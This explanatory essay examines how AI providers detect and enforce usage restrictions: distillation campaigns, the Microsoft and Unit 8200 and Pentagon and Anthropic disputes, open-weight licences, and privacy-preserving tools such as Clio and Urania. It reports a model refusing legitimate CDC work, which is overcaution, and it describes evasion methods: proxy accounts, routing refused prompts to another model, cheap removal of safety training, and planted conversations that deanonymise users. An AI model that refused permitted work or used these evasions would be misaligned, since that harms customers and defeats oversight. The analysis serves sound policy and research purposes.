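In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The companies reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access to AI models and run large numbers of false accounts. The most common routes to such accounts were education accounts, security research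 programmes and startup organisations, which all depend on who the customer claims to be. Anthropic has since tightened its checks on all three.

A typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning. Many honest customers also want this, so individual prompts were little evidence of misuse. But the companies sent variations of such prompts tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic. Anthropic traced Moonshot's campaign through request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff.

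Anthropic's September report describes much larger campaigns.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
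| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

Xiaomi's traffic averaged only about 13 exchanges per account per day. An ordinary programmer could easily send that many, so a limit on each account's use would not have exposed the campaign. Alibaba's traffic was more conspicuous, peaking at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or around 850 per account.

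By the time a provider sees a campaign's pattern clearly enough to justify a ban, the customer may already have the data it wanted. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to the second. Anthropic's research also found that someone copying a model can make significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

OpenAI reported a similar case in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes attempts, beginning in the first week of July 2026, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The company linked more than 15,000 accounts to the activity, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026).

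These numbers come from the companies that were copied, and Anthropic used its February disclosure to argue for US export controls on advanced chips. The accusations have some official support. eSecurity Planet reports in *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* that on 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA named six Chinese companies, including all of those in the table except Xiaomi. The agencies referred to "millions of requests" to several US models, which supports the claim that large campaigns took place but is too vague to confirm Anthropic's counts.

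### Why threat reports cannot give a violation rate

Threat reports are collections of cases. OpenAI's recent ones each cover one or two operations. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes two groups of accounts linked to China, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake Israel-based think tank run from Russia, and *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* describes the Latin American campaign and an Iranian one. Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found.

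The number of published cases depends on how many violations took place (*V*), the share the provider detected (*d*), and the share of those it chose to publish (*s*).

published cases = *V* × *d* × *s*

Outsiders see only the results of a provider's checks. Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported over 40 networks (OpenAI, 2025). If it caught half of all such networks and published one in ten of those, there were about 800. If it caught one in 20 and published one in 100, there were about 80,000. Even a complete list of banned accounts would give only *s*. Calculating a rate would also require the number of accounts or conversations the provider had checked.

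Percentages within a report have the same weakness. Of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, 67.3 per cent had used AI to build malware and similar tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). That figure describes only the attackers Anthropic caught. If malware is easier to recognise than phishing emails, for example, the figure overstates malware's share of all misuse. Trends are also hard to interpret. OpenAI banned more accounts in the summer of 2026, which could reflect more abuse, better detection or a stricter policy.

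A provider's interests also affect what it publishes. One of the two groups in OpenAI's June report had spread claims that AI data centres were raising families' electricity bills. OpenAI needs those data centres, so it has a stake in that debate. Its finding may well be correct, but readers cannot know which equally large operations it left out.

A provider also sees only the part of an operation that passes through its own models. The Russian operators in Latin America mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with it. The chikungunya platform sent a competitor's more permissive model the prompts that Claude was likely to refuse, so its use of Claude looked more innocent than its work as a whole.

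A provider could estimate the rate of violations by having trained reviewers judge a random sample of conversations against the policy, and then publish the estimate with a margin of error. The reviewers would still miss violations that depend on a hidden purpose, like those of the dating apps. They would also have to read the private conversations of customers whom nobody suspects of breaking the policy.

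### What privacy protections rule out

Human review can intrude on the privacy of people who never dealt with the provider. Anthropic discovered that Moonshot had secretly forwarded questions from users of its Kimi model to Claude. These included one person's analysis of surveillance footage, which tracked an individual through hundreds of cameras in the Chinese city of Chengdu, and an engineer's working passwords for several large companies. Those users thought they were talking to Kimi and had never accepted Anthropic's policy, but Anthropic uncovered what they had typed when it investigated.

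Providers can reduce this exposure by limiting who reads conversations, deleting them sooner, or storing none under zero data retention. Each protection prevents different checks. For deletion, the table below assumes that conversations are deleted after 30 days, as OpenAI's compliance logs are.

| Check | No human review | Deletion after 30 days | Zero data retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on a live prompt | Works | Works | Works |
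| Links between accounts through payments, addresses and timing | Works | Works if the provider keeps these data longer | Works if the provider keeps these data |
| Comparison of prompts across accounts | Automated only | Covers the last 30 days | Impossible after the event |
| Judgement of an ambiguous case | Impossible | Covers the last 30 days | Impossible after the event |
| Appeal that turns on what the user wrote | Automated only | Covers the last 30 days | The user must supply the text |

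Short retention periods hinder slow investigations most. OpenAI disclosed its distillation case on 30 September, about 12 weeks after the earliest activity it had observed. With only 30 days of stored text, an investigator who first looked at the accounts that day would have found nothing from July or most of August.

Under zero data retention, a provider could still record that a classifier had flagged a prompt, and ban accounts with many flags. But nobody could later read the prompts to check whether the flags were right, which matters because classifiers make mistakes and banned customers can appeal.

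Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want zero data retention, since their prompts may contain other people's confidential information. The chikungunya platform used zero data retention to hide the content of its requests. After Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to the platform, the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners that offered zero data retention. Anthropic concluded that safe access to advanced biological capabilities requires checking customers and their institutions and retaining some data.

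For their riskiest work, the security programmes already limit zero data retention, under which the provider does not store customers' prompts. OpenAI does not include it in Trusted Access for Cyber by default. Anthropic has required data retention for its Cyber Verification Program, but let customers with zero data retention set up a separate workspace for the programme. A hospital could then let the provider store its security team's prompts for review, but not its doctors' prompts.

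## Customers and models the provider cannot observe

Even under zero data retention, a provider can run a classifier on a live prompt and knows which account sent it. Providers have much less information about how some customers use their models. Governments keep data in private areas of commercial clouds and run AI models on classified networks. Anyone can also download an *open-weight model*, whose parameters the developer has published, and run it without the developer's involvement. The provider's use restrictions often still formally apply in these cases.

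### What Microsoft could see of Unit 8200

Microsoft's standard terms forbid customers from using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The unit had reportedly done so since 2022, in its own segregated area of Azure, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026). According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Media response*, Microsoft told The Guardian it had "no information" about the kind of data the unit planned to store.

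Microsoft had looked for violations only three months earlier, after complaints from staff and the public. It interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken the company's terms. It also said that its reviews could not cover customers' own servers or the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supply. The storage that The Guardian described was on Azure, so the May review missed a use that fell within its scope.

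Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review, but again nobody opened the ministry's files. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the review had relied on the company's own business records.

| Evidence | What Microsoft did or could do |
|---|---|
| Financial records and the ministry's use of storage and AI services | Inspected them |
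| Staff emails, messages and internal documents | Inspected them |
| Files the ministry stored on Azure | Did not open them, citing its privacy commitments to customers |
| Software on the ministry's own servers | Had no view of it |
| Cloud services the ministry bought from other companies | Had no view of them |

These records supported parts of The Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. On 25 September 2025 Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions. Microsoft said publicly only that it had found support for "elements" of the report, but sources told The Guardian that the company had informed Israeli officials that the unit had violated Microsoft's terms, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT*.

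Storage records are weak evidence of what the stored data contains. Leaked Microsoft documents reportedly mentioned 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands. That is enough space for about 400 million hours of calls at ordinary telephone quality (64 kilobits a second), or about 5 million hours of high-definition video (at 5 megabits a second), such as drone footage, which the ban on mass surveillance might not cover. Microsoft partly addressed this problem by inviting the ministry to show that its use had complied with the terms. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* reports the invitation but does not give the ministry's answer.

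Some Microsoft employees may have known more than the company's headquarters did. The Israeli newspaper Globes reported that Microsoft had investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary was open about the ministry's use, and that the subsidiary's head had left. The *Summary* mentions neither point, but some of its remedies fit that concern. Microsoft has opened an anonymous channel for employees to raise concerns about how customers use its technology. It is also reviewing how it oversees staff with security clearances in certain countries, who may not be free to tell headquarters what they see.

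IPJC (2026), a faith-based advocacy group, points out in a shareholder proposal that The Guardian, rather than Microsoft's own human rights checks, found the misuse. Smith similarly said that the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

The penalty also came too late to have much effect. GeekWire reported that the unit had moved the data in early August and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink* reports that Amazon and Google supply Israel's government under a contract that forbids them to restrict its use of their products, even when that use breaches their terms of service. If that contract covers the unit's data, Amazon would be barred from restricting the unit's use of its cloud.

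### Why the Pentagon refused Anthropic's two conditions

Anthropic was even less able to check on the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

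The court called this policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts and has no technical means of enforcing the two bans. Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic has no access to the scores, and the scoring system cannot block anything.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February 2026 to agree. Otherwise the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

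Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

The government had serious reasons for its position. Elected officials and the officers under them answer for military decisions, not software suppliers. The law already limits surveillance and the use of force, and Hegseth did not want a company to have a veto as well. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either ban. Commanders would find it hard to plan operations that depended on such calls.

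Models can also refuse legitimate government work. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic helped fix the problem. Nobody disputes that the department may choose another supplier.

The designation went much further than choosing another supplier. In a four-page memo justifying it, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also objected that the company's leadership had "questioned the use of their technology" during active operations, which he later explained referred to a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor. The court could not tell from the record what concern had prompted the remark, and Anthropic had assured the department that it did not object to the use. Without a log, a supplier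 has few ways to learn how a customer uses its model except by asking, and Michael treated such questioning as a reason for the designation.

During the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Maven, Palantir's military targeting system, reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*. If a person chose the target, the strike did not break the ban on autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no records to check whether a person did.

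### How two courts treated a vendor's influence

On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in the California court, struck down the designation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is on the department's systems. A deployed Claude model does not change by itself, and the department and cloud providers test each new model before anyone uses it. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued that it could not trust the company.

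Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. An email Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, did not help the government's case. He wrote about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

The government did better in Washington, where on 25 September 2026 a divided appeals court upheld the department's exclusion of Claude under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Writing for the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas described "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security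 risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

The court was also reluctant to overrule the military in wartime. In April it had refused to suspend the exclusion after weighing financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the department obtains AI during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

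The two rulings seem to disagree about how much power Anthropic has, but Anthropic can influence a deployed model without having access to it. Anthropic decides how to train each new version of Claude, and a tendency to refuse certain tasks would remain in the model wherever the department ran it. The department's tests might reveal such a tendency, but they can't cover every situation a model could face in a war. Katsas's concern is therefore reasonable, although it applies to every company that trains models for the military.

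Anthropic's best defence was that it could not enforce its own rules. If it had been able to read the department's prompts and block forbidden ones, its two bans would have been verifiable controls, but the government would also have had a much better argument that Anthropic could interfere with an operation. A vendor that wants military contracts now has a reason to give up the access it would need to check whether its customer keeps its promise.

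That reason may weaken if the appeals ruling is overturned. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers this likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. CCIA, a technology trade association with an interest in the outcome, criticises the decision in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for creating uncertainty for contractors.

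### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. It described the terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and added wording on surveillance a few days later. OpenAI says it upholds both of Anthropic's bans and a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. Its contract is more permissive than Anthropic's terms, but OpenAI kept more technical control.

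| | Anthropic's terms for Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement, as OpenAI describes it |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Specified uses forbidden | All lawful purposes allowed |
| Autonomous weapons | Lethal autonomous warfare forbidden | Independent control of weapons forbidden where law or department policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | Mass surveillance of Americans forbidden | Intentional domestic surveillance of Americans forbidden, consistent with applicable law |
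| Where the model runs | On systems that Anthropic cannot access | In the cloud only, not on devices such as drones |
| What the company can check | Nothing directly | OpenAI runs and updates its own classifiers, and staff with security clearances are involved |

The weapons clause adds little to the rules the department already must follow. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which is looser than a ban. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so the department could not loosen the restriction just by rewriting its policy.

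The technical safeguards could matter more than the wording because they might let OpenAI notice a violation that Anthropic would never see. In an internal memo that became part of the court record, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". That is a rival's judgement, but it would be hard to distinguish a lawful investigation from mass surveillance using a classifier that processes only prompts. Outsiders can't tell how well the safeguards work, since the system runs in a classified setting and nobody appears to have published an independent test of them.

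The Pentagon accepted this arrangement, which also weakens its argument about Anthropic. A company that can update the classifiers on a running system can interrupt an operation more directly than one that hands over a finished model. This suggests that the Pentagon objected less to technical influence than to a supplier that set limits beyond what the law requires and defended them in public.

### Licences for models that anyone can download

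Some developers of open-weight models attach an acceptable-use policy to the licence. Meta's licence for Llama 3 forbids military uses, espionage and the creation of malware, among other things. Anyone who passes the model on must include a copy of the licence. If a user breaks the rules, Meta may end their licence, and the user must then delete the model. Licences for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, require people who redistribute it to impose the same use restrictions on their own users. Other developers publish their models under standard software licences such as MIT, which do not restrict use.

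When someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, the prompts and answers stay there, so the developer has no log to check. The developer may have a list of people who accepted the licence before downloading, but not of those who got a copy from someone else. If the user rents computers from a cloud company, that company would learn about as much from its billing records as Microsoft learned about Unit 8200 from its own.

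Developers usually learn of violations from outsiders. In November 2024 Reuters reported in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* that researchers with links to China's army had adapted a Llama model for military intelligence work. Reuters found this in papers the researchers had published. Meta said the use was unauthorised and broke its policy, but it could not take back the model or switch it off. Days later Meta announced that it would let US national security agencies and their contractors use Llama, so whether military use was allowed then depended partly on which country's military was using it.

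Enforcement works better against people who distribute a model than against those who use it. Meta licensed its first Llama model only for research, but the model leaked in March 2023. Meta's takedown requests to websites could remove public links, but not copies that people had already saved.

Police can sometimes recover records of prompts that the developer lacks. In May 2024 the US Department of Justice announced charges against a Wisconsin man for allegedly using Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of children. Instagram had reported his account for sending such images, and investigators then found evidence of his prompts on his laptop. Stable Diffusion's licence also forbids using the model to exploit or harm minors, but the prosecution depended on criminal law, a search and the man having shared the images.

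Before releasing a model, developers can train it to refuse forbidden requests. This safeguard stays in the model's files but is easy to remove. In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model for less than $200.

### Who could have discovered a violation

| Setting | Who could have discovered a violation | How |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 8200 on Azure | Members of the unit, Microsoft staff who worked with it, and journalists | Direct knowledge of the project, or a leak. Microsoft's business records could support a suspicion |
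| Claude on military systems | Pentagon staff, contractors and official inspectors | Prompts and risk scores, where the department keeps them |
| OpenAI's models in the Pentagon's cloud | The same people, and OpenAI's cleared staff | The same records, and OpenAI's classifiers |
| An open-weight model on a private computer | People close to the user, police, and anyone who sees the results | A seized computer, a published paper or the model's output |

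In most of these cases, exposure depends on people who know about the use and are willing to reveal it. Suppose *n* people know about a violation, and each independently has a chance *q* of revealing it in a given year. The probability that at least one of them does so within *t* years is

1 − (1 − *q*)^(*nt*).

If 100 people know about a secret project and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of revealing it in a year, the probability of exposure within three years is about 78 per cent. With five people, it is about 7 per cent. The 0.5 per cent is invented, and people who work together do not decide independently, but the calculation shows why large projects are harder to hide than small ones. A system that stores millions of calls a day needs many engineers and analysts, and The Guardian found sources who knew about it.

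Employees are less likely to reveal a violation when the work is classified, because they may go to prison for doing so. Official inspectors could partly compensate for this, but they work for the government that Anthropic's terms were meant to restrict. With an open-weight model, the user may be the only person who knows about a violation, and a user who keeps the prompts and results private has little chance of being found out.

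## Summarising AI usage without exposing individual conversations

Checking customers' conversations by hand can expose people who did nothing wrong, as when Anthropic's investigation of Moonshot uncovered an engineer's working passwords. Some providers therefore have software read the conversations and give staff only a summary of what many users do. In principle, this summary can show that a forbidden use is common without revealing what any one customer wrote.

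### How Clio works

Anthropic's Clio is the best-documented tool of this kind. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the process:

1. A Claude model reads each conversation and records a few attributes, such as the language and the task the user wants done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
2. Another model converts each task description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm then groups the descriptions that lie closest together.
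3. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger Claude model reads a sample of the descriptions in each remaining group and writes a title and a two-sentence summary, again without private details.
5. A model checks every summary, and Clio removes any group whose summary still contains private information.

For the bank employee's prompt in the earlier example, Clio might leave out the customer's name and card number, describe the task as "draft a reply to a customer complaint" and put it in a group titled "Write customer service emails". Staff would see the title, the summary and the size of the group. Processing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

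To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known subjects. Clio assigned 94 per cent of them to the right subject, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. It was 84 per cent accurate on a second set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs. The lower figure matters more for checking restrictions, but some of the harmful subjects overlapped, and Claude's tendency to avoid them may have made the test conversations worse.

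The researchers also measured how much private information survived each step in 5,000 real conversations, counting anything that could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation. About 10 per cent of the raw conversations contained such information, as did 1.5 per cent of the individual descriptions and none of the group summaries. However, a Claude model made these judgements. It had scored 98 per cent on a test in which the researchers inserted invented private details, such as names and addresses, into harmless summaries. Such details are easier to spot than a combination of ordinary facts that identifies one person.

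### What changed when outsiders used it

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had run their own studies with the tool, now called Anthropic Insights. Each group wrote its own questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations per group. The researchers received only the resulting categories and their sizes. The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, users handed Claude work that affects other people or is hard to undo.

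The pilot showed that when nobody reads the conversations, a badly worded question can produce false categories without anyone noticing. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read. Some questions that worked there gave misleading results on conversations with Claude, whose users ask for different things. Anthropic withheld the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected such an error, according to its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026).

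Anthropic also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users from the results. They identified nobody, but linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project because the summary had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

### Why redaction and grouping give no guarantee

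Each of Clio's protections usually works, but nobody can calculate the chance that private information gets past all of them. That chance depends on how the language models behave and on what an attacker already knows.

Readers can sometimes use subtraction to get around the rule that hides small groups. Anthropic gives the example of 100 conversations sorted by how frustrated the user was. If the published figures are 70 per cent "low" and 29 per cent "medium", the one hidden conversation must have been "high".

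An attacker who can plant conversations in the data can learn much more. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested this in *CLIOPATRA* by running a copy of Clio on 1,000 public conversations and invented medical chats. Their attacker also knew each patient's age, gender and one symptom. When the copy used Claude models, the attacker identified the disease of 39 per cent of patients, against 22 per cent for an informed guess. An attacker who answered only when confident identified the disease of 17 per cent and was always right.

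Larger samples gave better protection. With 100,000 conversations, the cautious attacker succeeded for only 2 per cent of patients, even when told five symptoms, but still made no mistakes. Clio's final check did not help. Across four families of models, the AI checker flagged none of the 163 summaries that had revealed a patient's disease. It gave more than half of them the top privacy score, partly because they contained no names or locations.

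Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because outsiders learn which weeks a study covered only after it ends, and planted conversations would have to survive random sampling and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers or their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance, and that Anthropic itself has reported campaigns that sent Claude millions of messages. Anthropic is probably right that few people face this risk today, but its argument depends on attackers having limited means, which can change. One of the critics, Peter Kairouz, also helped design Google's rival system, Urania.

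### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person's data, whatever an attacker already knows. Take an analysis *M* that includes some randomness, and two datasets *x* and *x′* that are identical except that one of them includes a particular person's data. For every set of possible results *E*, the analysis must satisfy

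Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + δ.

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.1, adding or removing one person changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.11. If ε is 1, the factor is at most 2.72. The relaxed version also allows a very small extra probability, δ (delta), such as one in 100,000. In the strict version, δ is zero.

An analyst can meet this condition for a simple count by adding random noise. Suppose a company wants to publish how many staff asked a chatbot about bankruptcy. The true number is three if Ana asked and two if she did not. With ε = 1, a standard method adds a whole number *k* with probability 0.462 × e^(−|*k*|), so it leaves the count unchanged 46 per cent of the time.

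| Published count | Probability if Ana asked | Probability if she did not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3% | 17.0% |
| 2 | 17.0% | 46.2% |
| 3 | 46.2% | 17.0% |
| 4 | 17.0% | 6.3% |

In every row, one probability is 2.72 times the other. Before seeing the published count, a colleague might know whether everyone else had asked and think it equally likely that Ana had or had not. After seeing it, the colleague could be at most 73 per cent sure either way.

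The noise does not grow with the count. If 4,000 people had asked about bankruptcy, the published figure would be within three of the truth about 97 per cent of the time. But each new result about the same people adds to the privacy loss. Two counts, each with ε = 1, have a combined ε of 2, so a detailed report needs either more noise or a weaker guarantee.

### What Urania gains and loses

Google researchers applied this idea to chatbot conversations. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, begin much as Clio does, with a model that describes each conversation in a sentence and converts the sentence into numbers. The rest of the process differs:

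1. A differentially private algorithm finds the centres of the groups, and Urania assigns each conversation to the nearest centre.
2. Urania adds noise to the size of each group and skips the group if the noisy size is too small.
3. For a sample of conversations in each remaining group, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent.
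4. Another model writes the group's summary from these keywords alone.

The model that writes the summary never receives a conversation, so it cannot leak one. This guarantee holds even if a language model fails to remove a private detail earlier in the process.

Urania's privacy protections make its summaries less detailed. Liu and colleagues ran Urania and a simplified version of Clio on the same public conversations and measured how many of the simplified Clio's topics Urania also found.

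| Setting | ε for grouping | ε for keywords | Topics also found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy noise | No limit | No limit | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 27% |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the weakest private setting to 300 at the strongest. The simplified Clio put a conversation in which a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Even so, an AI judge preferred Urania's summaries 62 to 70 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues suspect that people would be more likely than the AI judge to notice the missing detail. In a separate AI rating, both systems scored less than 1.4 out of 5.

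Even at the strongest setting, the formal guarantee is modest. Urania also uses an ε of 1 for group sizes and another 1 for choosing the keyword list, bringing the total to 5, which allows a factor of 148. The guarantee also covers one conversation at a time, so someone who has 20 conversations has much weaker protection. In practice the noise still helps. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked a version of Urania with an ε of 25, using Claude models, the cautious attacker's answers were right only 48 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent against Clio.

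*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) reports that Google has since used Urania on real prompts for making and editing images. A newer Google method, described in *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), recovers some of the lost detail. It starts from the questions analysts want answered, sorts conversations into categories and subcategories, and publishes an artificial table with roughly the same statistics as the real one. On questions with a definite answer, the method scored 12.7 percentage points higher on average than the best earlier one.

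### Counting with fixed labels

OpenAI took a simpler approach in its 2025 study, *How People Use ChatGPT*. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used automated classifiers to give each message one of a set of labels chosen in advance. Software removed personal details from the sample of about 1.1 million conversations before the classifiers ran. No member of the research team saw the messages, according to Harvard's HBS AI Institute. Users asked for information or advice in about 49 per cent of messages, asked ChatGPT to perform a task in 40 per cent, and expressed something without asking for either in 11 per cent, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

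Fixed labels reveal less about individuals than freely written summaries do, but the study offered no formal privacy guarantee. Where it combined usage with other data about users, it reported only on groups of at least 100 people. Annamalai and colleagues point out that an attacker could still learn something from a rare label, or plant conversations to push a small group over the minimum.

Fixed labels are useful for checking a restriction mainly because they can measure how common a particular forbidden use is. Anthropic itself recommends classifiers for this purpose and warns against using Clio's groups. Two runs on the same data produce different groups, and Claude tends to describe minor problems in strong language, so it may call ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". If Claude must name a problem in every conversation, it will find one in each.

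A classifier that makes too many mistakes to justify accusing anyone can still give a good estimate of the total. Let *v* be the share of conversations that break a rule, *t* the share of those that the classifier flags, and *f* the share of harmless conversations that it flags. The share it flags overall is *vt* + (1 − *v*)*f*, so

*v* = (share flagged − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

Suppose a classifier flags 20,000 of a million conversations, or 2 per cent, and earlier tests showed that it catches 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless conversations. The true share of violations is then (0.02 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or about 1.1 per cent. Almost half of the flagged conversations are harmless, but the estimate is still accurate if the error rates are. If the classifier actually flagged 1.5 per cent of harmless conversations, the true share would be about half as large,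 so providers should publish the error rates with the estimate.

### Why summaries miss the lone violator

Private summaries work well when many people break a rule. The company in the earlier data loss prevention example had 180 forbidden prompts among 18,000 a month. If a classifier found them all and the company published the count with ε = 1, the figure would almost always be between 177 and 183. Managers would learn that their policy was failing and could supply a better approved tool, without anyone reading a prompt.

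One violator is a different matter, because differential privacy exists to hide a single person's effect on the results. Suppose an analyst raises an alarm whenever the published figures look suspicious, and let *a* be the chance of a false alarm when nobody has broken the rule. If one person has, the definition limits the chance of an alarm to

e^ε × *a* + δ.

With ε = 1, a false alarm rate of 1 per cent and a negligible δ, the analyst would detect a lone violator at most 2.7 per cent of the time. Detecting a lone violator half the time would require a false alarm rate of at least 18 per cent. Even a correct alarm would not identify the violator, so nobody could be penalised without further investigation, and the alarm alone would do little to deter others.

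At an ε of 5 or more, as in Urania, this limit is much looser, but rare uses disappear for another reason. Methods that discover categories in the data have to suppress those with very few conversations, since the name of a category can itself give someone away. SHIP publishes a newly discovered category only if its noisy count exceeds

1 + σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − δ),

where σ is the typical size of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 10 and δ is one in 100,000, the threshold is about 44, and a category that contains one conversation has a one in 100,000 chance of appearing. SHIP also adds likely categories from a language model's general knowledge. A forbidden use could therefore appear on the list anyway, but noise would still obscure a count of one.

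Clio has no formal privacy guarantee, but its minimum group size also hides individual cases. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. In the Victorian child protection department, a summary might have shown that staff were drafting court reports with ChatGPT, but it would have hidden the one report that caused the investigation.

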